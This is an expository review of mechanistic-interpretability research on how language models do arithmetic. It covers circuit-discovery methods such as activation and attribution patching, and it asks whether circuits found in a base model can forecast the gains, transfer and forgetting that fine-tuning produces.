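# Forecasting the effects of arithmetic fine-tuning from mechanisms found in the base model

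## What is being forecast, and how circuits are found

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples to make it better at something in particular. Arithmetic is a convenient test case because the problems are easy to generate and the answers are easy to check. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network's behaviour by how its internal parts work, have also studied arithmetic closely and can identify many of the parts a pretrained model uses to add and subtract. It is much less clear whether findings about the pretrained model can be used to predict what fine-tuning will do.

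*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, answered 18% of additions and subtractions within 300 correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on problems outside the training set to 79%. Suppose a team has only the base model (the pretrained model before the fine-tuning in question) and a few thousand of these arithmetic problems with their answers. Before paying for a fine-tuning run, the team would like to know, among other things, how much accuracy will improve.

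A forecast here is a statement about the effects of fine-tuning that someone commits to before the fine-tuning starts. It can have four targets. The first is the gain on the trained skill, in this case the rise from 18% to 79%. The second is transfer, meaning improvement on skills that were not in the fine-tuning data. Practice at 212 − 87 might help with larger numbers, with the same calculation inside a word problem, or with nothing else. The third is forgetting, the loss of a skill that the base model had. The same Pythia model got about 40% of multiplications and divisions right before any fine-tuning, and training on addition and subtraction could lower that accuracy. The fourth is which components will change. Few users of a model care about this for its own sake, but it is the target closest to what interpretability researchers measure, and it helps distinguish a forecast based on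 a correct account of the model from a lucky guess about accuracy.

### The parts, and what training does to them

Pythia is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, symbols) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it twice. The attention heads add their output first, and then a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds its own (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

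Attention heads move information between positions. For the prompt "7 + 12 =", the model has to produce the answer at the equals sign, so attention heads must bring information about the 7, the 12 and the plus sign there. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier positions it draws on, and others determine what it copies from them.

The MLP works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of vectors. The key vector sets how strongly the neuron responds to the current residual stream. The neuron then multiplies its value vector by the strength of that response and adds the result back to the stream. Because heads and neurons both add to the stream, we can ask how much any one of them contributed to the score of "19".

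Fine-tuning changes the weights but not this layout. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers supply the correct answers, and each training step adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The difference matters for a model that starts at 18%, because reinforcement learning has no correct answer to reinforce on a problem where every attempt was wrong, while supervised training can still push the model towards an answer it would never have produced.

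Either kind of training can update all the weights or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A square matrix 2,048 wide has about 4.2 million entries, while at rank 8 the two added matrices have 32,768 between them, or 0.8% as many. On the task within 300, Wang and colleagues reached 72.6% with LoRA at rank 2, which trained 0.11% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and 80.5% at rank 32, slightly above the result of full fine-tuning. The base model may already have had most of the machinery and needed only a small change, but these results don't establish that, because the rank limits how complicated the change to each matrix can be, not how many heads and MLPs the change reaches. The results do mean that a forecast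 has to specify the training method along with the data.

### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on a task. The components, called nodes, are usually single attention heads and whole MLP blocks. Each connection, or edge, runs from one node to a later one and represents the part of the later node's input that the earlier node wrote into the residual stream. A circuit does not show which parts of a node contribute to the behaviour. If the whole MLP in layer 14 is one node, for example, researchers have to score its neurons separately to find out which ones contribute.

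To find a circuit, researchers start with two prompts that differ in a controlled way. The clean prompt might be "7 + 12 =" and the corrupted prompt "7 − 12 =". They also need a number that summarises the output, such as the logit of 19 minus the logit of −5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that this logit difference is a better choice than accuracy, because accuracy stays the same when even a large effect does not change the top answer.

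Activation patching then goes as follows. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, that is, the outputs of all the components. Run it again on the clean prompt, but replace the activation of one component with its stored value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference collapses, that component was carrying something that distinguishes addition from subtraction. If nothing happens, it was not, or another component made up for the loss. (Some researchers patch in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one.)

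The choice of prompts affects which heads this procedure can find. Both of our prompts contain a 7 and a 12, so a head that only moves the 12 to the equals sign has the same activation in both runs. Patching it has no effect, even though the model could hardly add without it. If the contrasting prompt were "7 + 15 =", patching would reveal the head. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that researchers define a circuit relative to a behaviour, a metric and a contrast. A forecast based on a circuit therefore depends on those choices too.

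Activation patching is a direct causal test, but it needs a separate run of the model for every component. In GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges. The usual shortcut is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation. Write a for a component's activation on the clean prompt, a′ for its activation on the corrupted one, and L for the logit difference. Then

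effect of the patch ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the rate at which L changes as the activation changes. A single backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives this gradient for all components at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the idea to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. They scored every edge in the model using two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, then kept the edges with the largest scores.

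The shortcut is less accurate because a gradient describes small changes, and swapping a whole activation is not a small change. When Syed and colleagues compared the two scores on a small model that completes Python documentation, the match was weak (R² of 0.27), and the shortcut made effects look about twice as large as they were. Even so, averaged over three tasks, the circuits it found were closer to those people had worked out by hand than were the circuits found by an older method built on activation patching. So the approximation may be good enough to sort edges even if it measures individual edges poorly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the network downstream of the patched component. They propose computing the next term of the approximation as a check. If that term is about as large as the first estimate,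 even the sign of the estimate is in doubt.

Integrated gradients offer another remedy. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient at the clean prompt is only 0.1. The estimated effect is (1 − 3) × 0.1 = −0.2, which looks negligible. But the gradient may be small merely because the output has levelled off near the clean prompt. So one runs the model on several mixtures of the two prompts' input vectors and averages the gradients. If five mixtures give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the estimate becomes −1.0. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method of Hanna and colleagues, does this for edges. For an edge from node u to node v,

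score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · average of ∂L/∂zᵥ over the mixtures

where zᵥ is the input to v. The sender supplies the difference in activation and the receiver supplies the sensitivity. Averaging also rescues metrics that plain attribution patching cannot handle. KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities lie from the original ones, is at its minimum on the unpatched clean run, so every gradient there is zero and so is every score.

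Many researchers combine attribution patching, which is fast, with activation patching, which is exact. In their study of arithmetic in Llama-3 models, Naganna and colleagues used attribution patching to pick 2,000 candidate neurons per layer, reranked them by activation patching, and kept the top 200.

### Checking a circuit: faithfulness

A ranked list of edges gives only a candidate circuit. To test it, researchers keep the circuit intact, replace everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt (or with averages over many prompts), and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. The fraction that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

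Take some invented figures. On the clean prompt the full model gives a logit difference of 4, and on the corrupted prompt −2. With only the circuit intact, the clean prompt gives 2.8. Hanna and colleagues measure from the corrupted baseline:

faithfulness = (2.8 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.8 / 6 = 80%

Wang and colleagues instead divide the performance gap between model and circuit by the model's own performance, then subtract the result from 1. With the same figures, the same circuit would score 1 − (4 − 2.8)/4 = 70%. Researchers also differ in what they leave intact. Naganna and colleagues keep all the attention heads and all the early layers running normally while they test their neurons, which is an easier test than replacing everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

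A faithful circuit reproduces the model's behavior, including its mistakes. If the base model ranks 18 above 19 as the answer to 7 + 12, a faithful circuit does too. Many studies, including that of Naganna and colleagues, avoid this issue by keeping only the problems the model already solves. That makes sense for explaining successful arithmetic. But our team's model starts at 18% accuracy, so the same filter would discard more than four fifths of the problems, and those are the ones on which the team hopes for improvement. If the team keeps them, a circuit found on mostly wrong answers may be one for estimating the rough size of a number or for producing the format of an answer, and fine-tuning need not build on either.

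### Three grades of evidence

Studies that connect circuits with fine-tuning differ a good deal in how much they could tell our team, and it helps to grade them.

The before-and-after comparison is the weakest grade of evidence for forecasting. Researchers find a circuit in the base model, find another in the fine-tuned model, and describe what changed. This can refute a theory of fine-tuning, such as one that implies the same edges stay in use when they do not. But the researchers already know the outcome when they explain it, and an explanation that fits one finished run may have fitted the opposite result equally well.

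Circuit-guided training is a stronger grade of evidence. Researchers use the base model's circuit to choose which heads or layers to train, and compare the result with training an equal number chosen at random. If the guided choice works better, the base circuit held some information about where training is effective. This doesn't show that the circuit could have been used to predict the size of the gain, or what happens in ordinary fine-tuning, where all the weights can change. The choice must also use only the base model. Wang and colleagues' version of LoRA gives higher rank to the layers whose edges changed most between the base model and a finished fine-tuned one, so it mixes this grade with the weaker one.

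Only the scored forecast answers the question directly. Before training, our team would write down that accuracy within 300 will land between 75% and 85%, that multiplication will lose no more than two points, that word problems will improve by at least ten, and that a named set of heads will account for most of the change. It would then train the model and check which predictions were right, preferably over many models and tasks, since one success proves little. The forecast must also draw on the circuit. A team that predicts 80% because its last model reached 80% may well be right, but it could have made the same prediction without looking inside the model.

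## How base models do arithmetic, and what each account predicts

A forecast based on a circuit needs some account of what the circuit computes. There is little dispute that attention heads bring the problem to the equals sign, where MLPs in the middle and late layers then produce the answer. How the MLPs do this is less clear. Researchers have described the computation as a collection of rules of thumb, as rotation on circles, and as separate processing of the units, tens and hundreds digits. They studied pretrained models without fine-tuning them, so their results fall outside the three grades of evidence, and anything these accounts imply about fine-tuning is still inference.

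### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four base models and described Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in the most detail. Their prompts had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with operands (the two numbers) of at most 300. They used only problems that the model solved correctly, and patched in activations from an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". Six attention heads, together with the MLPs, were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 heads. This circuit of heads and MLPs had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators.

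They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from the model's activations. The probes succeeded only at the equals sign, starting about halfway through the model's 32 layers. So the researchers patched the neurons in the later layers one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 per operator across 16 layers.

To see what a neuron responds to, they plotted its activation for every pair of operands. Many of the plots showed patterns that a person can recognise, and the researchers sorted these into five types of heuristic:

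- Range: an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Modulo: an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, for example when the first operand is even.
- Digit pattern: a number has particular digits in particular places, such as a 1 in the hundreds and a 2 in the units.
- Identical operands: both numbers are the same. In subtraction, such neurons raise the score of 0.
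- Multiple results: the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type occurs only in division.

An algorithm then matched neurons to heuristics. For a heuristic that covers k of the possible prompts, the algorithm takes the k prompts on which a neuron is most active (or, for a neuron that acts on the answer directly, the k prompts on which it raises the correct answer most). If the heuristic covers at least 60% of those prompts, the algorithm labels the neuron with that heuristic. A neuron can get several labels. The algorithm labelled 91% of the important neurons, but this figure depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they chose the 60% threshold after judging false matches by hand.

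To compute 226 − 68, the model's first MLP processes each number separately and adds simple facts about it. For example, one neuron responds to 226 because it is above 100, and another responds to 68 because it ends in 8. Three attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, one in layer 2 for the minus sign, one in layer 15 for 68 and one in layer 16 for 226. In layer 24, neuron 12439 activates because the difference lies between 150 and 180. It raises the scores of numbers in that range but cannot distinguish 158 from 157 or 171. As an invented example, if a second neuron responded to results ending in 8 and a third to results with a 5 in the tens place, the second would favour 158, 168 and 178 within the range and the third would favour 150 to 159, so only 158 would gain from all three. Many other neurons contribute almost nothing, such as one in layer 29 that responds to multiples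 of 8 and one in layer 30 that responds to identical operands, since neither condition holds here. The correct answer gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score slightly.

Two ablation experiments, in which the researchers set selected neurons to zero, are evidence that these neurons contribute to the model's answers. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on problems that did not. The model kept most of its accuracy because each problem fits several heuristics and the others still contribute. In the second experiment, the researchers removed, for each problem, neurons from all the heuristics that fit it. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer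 chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues considered whether wrong answers arise because too few heuristics cover the problem or because the heuristics that cover it promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it failed. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against a shortage of heuristics. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was lower on the failed problems, but only slightly, so with 100 problems this is weak evidence that the heuristics were too weak. If that explanation held up, it would matter a good deal to our team, because scaling up the output of neurons that already respond to the right problems should be easier than forming a missing heuristic from scratch. But Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right on these prompts, while Pythia-6.9B gets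 only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and the reasons for Pythia's errors could be quite different.

Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the heuristics develop during pretraining, using checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Step 23,000 is the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, so the analysis doesn't cover how the first heuristics arose. The neurons of the final model appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing matching neurons hurt accuracy at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism. If fine-tuning simply continues this process, it should strengthen old heuristics and add new ones of the same kind. However, Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental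 changes to training and architecture. They were contrasting such changes with methods like adjusting activations after training, and they did not test fine-tuning.

Under this account, gains should be patchy. A training problem with the answer 158 strengthens the neurons that respond to 158, including the one for 150 to 180, but that neuron does nothing for a problem whose answer is 412. Accuracy should rise most where the training problems are dense and least for the ranges and remainders they happen to miss. Transfer to other operators is harder to call. Averaged over pairs of operators, the neurons common to both make up 54% of the two sets combined, and since the sets are equally large, this means that two operators share roughly 70% of their neurons. Training on subtraction would therefore change many neurons that addition uses, but the overlap does not tell us whether addition would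 gain or lose. (Naganna and colleagues' question of whether heuristic neurons also serve sums in words and code raises the same problem for transfer between formats.)

### Numbers on circles

The label "results from 150 to 180" describes when a neuron responds, but not how information about the difference reached it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) start earlier in the computation and ask how the model represents a number.

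The idea comes from a much smaller system, a one-layer transformer that learned only modular addition, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network turns each number into an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on several circles at once, and adding 1 changes the angle by a different amount on each circle.

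To look for something similar in a real language model, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the numbers 0 to 360 through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and took the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into repeating waves, showed strong components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100, partly because it was also strong and partly because we count in base 10. For the numbers 0 to 99 they also found a direction along which the representation grows roughly in a straight line. Circles plus a line make a helix, so they modelled the residual stream for a number a as

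h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fitted by regression. Nine numbers thus stand in for a vector of 4,096.

To add 27 and 35 on the circle with period 10, the model places 27 at seven tenths of a turn (252°) and 35 at five tenths (180°). The angles add up to 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, or two tenths of a turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 126°, and their sum of 223.2° corresponds to 62. This circle alone would be enough if the representation were exact, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the period-10 circle, so a little noise could turn 62 into 61 or 64. The period-100 circle therefore gives the rough size, and the circles with shorter periods fix the last digit. The line helps to tell 62 from 162, which the circles cannot separate.

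In GPT-J, a straight line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 almost perfectly (R² of 0.997), but the line alone is not enough to add accurately. When Kantamneni and Tegmark simulated addition by adding positions along the line, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

In GPT-J, the steps appear to go as follows:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
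2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices to the final position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The causal tests are fairly strong. The researchers ran GPT-J on a corrupted sum and replaced the activation for the first operand with the helix's nine-number reconstruction of the correct operand. This raised the logit of the correct answer by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the model's real activation. A reconstruction from the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect, so the formula cannot fit just anything.

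The helix account has several gaps, some of which matter for our team. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs build the helix for a + b. They suspect trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but could not isolate that calculation in the model. The helix for a + b fits less well in Llama3.1-8B, and they think this model probably uses modified or additional algorithms. The helix also does worse than the statistical summary on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on a simple equation. Finally, all the sums in the study had operands below 100, while our team's problems go up to 300. This difference matters because GPT-J's representation jumps at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different space.

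When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Errors of −10 were no more common where the units digits required a carry, which suggests that forgotten carries don't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the conversion from helix to scores. A shift of 10 leaves a number's position unchanged on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so if the answer is 62, then 52 and 72 also score well. Only the slow circle and the line distinguish them from 62. Nikankin and colleagues, with a different method and mostly a different model, also traced errors to weak promotion of the right answer at the end. If this final step is the weak one, a team could predict that fine-tuning will mainly change the late MLPs and that errors of exactly 10 will be among the first to disappear.

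Because all sums use the same circles, learning to read the circles more cleanly on some sums should also help with others. It might even help outside arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes trained to find the circles using only addition could also steer Llama's answers on cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. In the same study, only a few neurons matter for addition, and they fall into groups by period, which suggests that heuristic neurons and circles may be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

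However, a team cannot assume that its model has the circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds that in models trained on addition from scratch, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether periodic structure appears. If answers take several tokens, the model has to compute each token as a remainder, and circles emerge. If an answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representation the model learns depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Some of the earlier evidence for periodic features in language models came from a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on addition, so that evidence is of limited use for judging what base models contain.

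### Digit by digit

People who add on paper treat the units, tens and hundreds separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that models do something similar, even those such as Llama 3 that read and write 347 as a single token.

They gave the models three-digit additions and subtractions without carries and ranked neurons by Fisher score. The score is high when a neuron is similarly active on all problems that share a digit sum in some position, say 7 + 1 in the units, and differently active on the rest. The top-scoring neurons for a position form its candidate circuit. To test the units circuit, they copied only the units neurons' activations from a source problem, 261 + 512 = 773, into a base problem, 347 + 231 = 578. If those neurons handle the units digit and nothing else, the answer should become 573.

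The swaps changed additions in Llama 3 8B to exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%, and for subtraction they were lower still. The modules are not fully separate, since the units swap in Llama 3 8B sometimes changed the tens digit as well. These results use whichever Fisher-score threshold worked best for each circuit, so they are somewhat inflated. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to at least one circuit, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. A forecast that names 60% of the neurons as likely to change is therefore not very informative.

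The modules do not seem to handle carries. When Baeumel and colleagues copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model's answer mostly moved from 578 towards 572. With the carry it would have been 582. They conclude that other components probably handle carries, but did not identify those components. Large models may have no systematic procedure for carries. According to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), the training data of large pretrained models never required them to learn one, while a small transformer trained only on multiplication, with spaces between the digits, does form an explicit representation of the carry. If so, fine-tuning on problems with many carries might produce a new mechanism, which no study of the base model could have located beforehand.

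Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of digit circuits, which would reconcile the two accounts. A neuron for even results looks like part of a units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 looks like part of a hundreds circuit. They inspected the 20 neurons most sensitive to each digit in each layer and found that the heuristics usually matched the digit. They call this analysis exploratory, and selecting neurons by digit sensitivity made a match more likely. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' neurons fit the idea poorly. One promotes 250 to 259, which depends on the hundreds and tens digits together. Another responds to multiples of 8, and no single digit determines whether a three-digit number is a multiple of 8. The evidence therefore supports at most roughly what Baeumel and colleagues claim, that heuristic neurons are in part fragments of digit circuits.

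If the digit modules are real, a modest training set should improve addition substantially. There are only 100 possible pairs of units digits, so 3,000 problems would contain each pair about 30 times, although they cover a tiny share of all sums up to 300. Practice with 7 + 1 in one problem should help in every other problem that contains it. Transfer from addition to subtraction looks less likely, because the two operations shared only 9% to 20% of their top 100 neurons, depending on the digit. The heuristics study found much more overlap between operators, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The two groups ranked neurons by different criteria, one by how well a neuron distinguishes digit sums and the other by its effect on the answer, so a forecast of transfer would depend on the ranking used.

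### Changing answers through chosen neurons

Zeroing a neuron shows that the model needs it, but pushing the model towards a particular wrong answer is a stricter test. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, did this for addition in Llama3-8B. They first picked the 320 neurons with the largest effects under activation patching. Zeroing these cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the answer from the 320 activations and used its weights to rank the neurons for each digit.

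For example, to change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, the researchers set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activation on problems whose answers end in 7. Over all pairs of digits, this method produced the intended change in 81.4% of cases for the units and 68.1% for the tens. For the hundreds, it worked in only 39.0% of cases, even with 100 neurons. The units results in a smaller and a larger Llama model were 49.4% and 42.3%, respectively. These neurons do causally affect the digits in the answer, but the degree of control varies a lot between digit positions and models.

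How often the edit failed depended on the new digit. Changing a final 0 to a 1 worked in 98.6% of cases and to a 9 in 93.4%, but changing it to a 4 worked in only 29.9%. 0 and 9 are neighbours on a circle with period 10, though they are far apart on a number line. Du and colleagues suspect that this pattern is linked to the helix, but leave the question for later work.

They also tried the method on problems that Llama3-8B gets wrong, and it corrected 213 of 388 errors in the units digit. Someone has to supply the right digit, so the method can't improve a model in use, but the result shows that changing the activations of about 100 neurons was enough to fix more than half of these errors. Fine-tuning could in principle make a comparably small correction, though this result doesn't show whether training would find that correction or a different one.

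A result from Du and colleagues complicates the bag-of-heuristics account. Using Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure, they could label only 66 of their 320 neurons. Their narrower list of heuristics, which covered only single digits of the result, must explain part of the drop from 91%. Still, their classifier could predict the digits from the same neurons with over 90% accuracy, so the neurons carried information that labels based on each neuron's strongest responses did not capture, and a forecast that relies on such labels would miss it.

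### Where the predictions part

The accounts overlap. A neuron that reads one point on the period-10 circle responds to answers ending in a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit-pattern heuristic, and Baeumel and colleagues would probably place it in the units circuit. A forecaster needs to know how much of what fine-tuning changes is common to all sums. None of the accounts gives the size of the gain, so our team could not have used them to forecast the rise from 18% to 79%, but they do differ on where the gains should fall.

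These accounts all describe models that already add well, or the problems that weaker models get right. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which is good at simple arithmetic, with GPT-2 XL, which is not. They converted the residual stream into a prediction after every attention block and every MLP. They found that attention brought in the operands and the MLPs combined them in the better model, but found no such division of labour in GPT-2 XL. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot establish a rule, but a base model that scores 18% may have much less for fine-tuning to build on than Llama3-8B. Even GPT-NeoX-20B got at most 12% of three-number problems right, and in 62% of three-number problems, at most one operand showed up clearly after any attention block. Better MLPs would not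 fix that, so fine-tuning on two-number problems might transfer poorly to three-number ones, whichever account of the MLPs is correct.

The base model's measured accuracy also depends on the prompt. GPT-J solved 80.5% of additions of numbers below 100 when Kantamneni and Tegmark told it to output only a number, and 23% of additions with operands up to 300 when Nikankin and colleagues gave it the bare sum. Larger numbers must explain some of the gap, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also report that GPT-J did significantly worse on their problems when given bare prompts. Part of what fine-tuning adds may therefore be the habit of answering with a number, which has little to do with whether the model computes using heuristics, circles or digits.

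A team could distinguish the accounts by leaving some problems out of the training set. Suppose it removes every problem with an answer from 150 to 159. If the model uses independent heuristics, accuracy on those answers should rise less than elsewhere, because the neurons for that range get no direct training, though the neurons for the last digit do. If it uses a shared read-out from circles, accuracy on the missing answers should rise almost as much as on the rest. Digit modules predict about the same, because answers such as 54 and 257 also train the model to produce a 5 in the tens place. Removing all problems with carries would distinguish modules from circles. If separate components handle carries, they would get no training, and accuracy on problems like 27 + 35 should lag behind. If the model uses rotation, those problems should improve along with the others, because the period-100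 circle gives 62 directly, without a separate carry step.

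## The view that fine-tuning strengthens what is already there

The previous section described mechanisms that a model has before fine-tuning. The simplest guess is that fine-tuning improves these mechanisms and adds little else. Researchers who hold this view expect amplification, in which the same components keep their function but have a larger effect on the output.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is often ten to a thousand times lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining. They also think it unlikely that a model pretrained on a huge corpus lacks every capability relevant to the new task. If the model already has some of those capabilities, small training steps will probably change it only slightly.

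If fine-tuning usually amplifies existing mechanisms, a circuit found in the base model already provides a large part of a forecast. Our team could expect the rise from 18% to 79% to come mostly from heads and neurons that Pythia already uses for sums. We could also expect other tasks that depend on those heads to improve, and old skills to survive, since fine-tuning would have overwritten very little. This view developed in studies from 2023 and 2024, and much of the later work concerns reinforcement learning.

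### The same heads before and after arithmetic training

The most detailed case study is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024). They compared the open model Llama-7B with Goat-7B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on synthetic arithmetic expressions using LoRA. They studied entity tracking, the ability to follow which thing is where in a text, because it had improved as a side effect of the arithmetic training. Because they did not study how either model does arithmetic, the paper gives a forecaster evidence about transfer to another task but no direct evidence about what happens to a circuit for sums.

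Each test text describes seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should continue with "apple". Random guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B got 66% right and Goat-7B got 82%.

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, the researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component sends to another. They worked backwards from the answer, first finding the heads that affect the output directly and then the heads that feed those. After they dropped the heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 remained, in four groups:

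- 5 structure readers, at the earlier mention of the box's label, gather information from that part of the text.
- 20 position detectors, at the label in the final question, pick up where the right object stands in the text.
- 7 position transmitters carry that position to the last token.
- 40 value fetchers use it to attend to the object's own token and copy "apple" into the output.

The evidence that the middle groups carry a position, rather than the label or the object, comes from a patching test. Suppose the original text contains a question about its second box. The researchers run the model on another text, with different objects and labels and a question about its first box, and copy the heads' outputs from that run into the original run. If those heads carry a position, the model should now name the first object in the original text. By this test, about 70% of the detectors and transmitters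 carry positions. The test did not show what the structure readers do, so their name is based only on where they attend.

The researchers then tested this list of 72 heads, unchanged, in three fine-tuned models. The models were Goat-7B; Vicuna-7B, which is Llama-7B fine-tuned on chat conversations; and FLoat-7B, which the researchers trained themselves on Goat's data without LoRA. In each model, they replaced the output of every head not on the list with its average and left all the MLPs running.

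| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of base circuit alone | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% | 88% |

The base circuit thus restores at least 88% of each tuned model's performance, while random sets of heads of the same size restore almost nothing. This result could have come out otherwise. If fine-tuning had moved the task to different heads, the old list would have failed. (Since Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the problems, reuse is less surprising than it would be for a skill the model lacked.)

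Llama-7B already had most of that 88% before fine-tuning, though. Fine-tuning added 16 points in Goat-7B, where the base circuit alone reaches 73%. That is 7 points above the base model, and the gain in FLoat-7B is 6 points. By this rough count, the original heads account for less than half of the improvement, and the rest requires heads outside the base circuit.

When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat-7B afresh, they found a circuit of 175 heads, which they describe as approximately a superset of the original circuit. Counted group by group, it contains 54 of the original 72 heads, including all the structure readers but only 27 of the 40 value fetchers. The added heads fall into the same four groups and do the same jobs, so the researchers describe the mechanism as enhanced rather than new. The growth from 72 to 175 heads is partly a result of their own choices, because path patching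 ranks heads without setting a cut-off, and they started with 90 heads in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat-7B.

Running the Goat circuit in the unmodified base model gave better support for amplification than the 88% does. With only those 175 heads active, Llama-7B's accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. Much of Goat's advantage was therefore already available in the base model, and the researchers suspect that some of the silenced heads had been making correct answers less likely. The FLoat circuit raised Llama-7B's accuracy only to 69%, so the size of the effect varies a lot. The Goat result also could not have served as a forecast, because the researchers found the 175 heads by searching the fine-tuned model.

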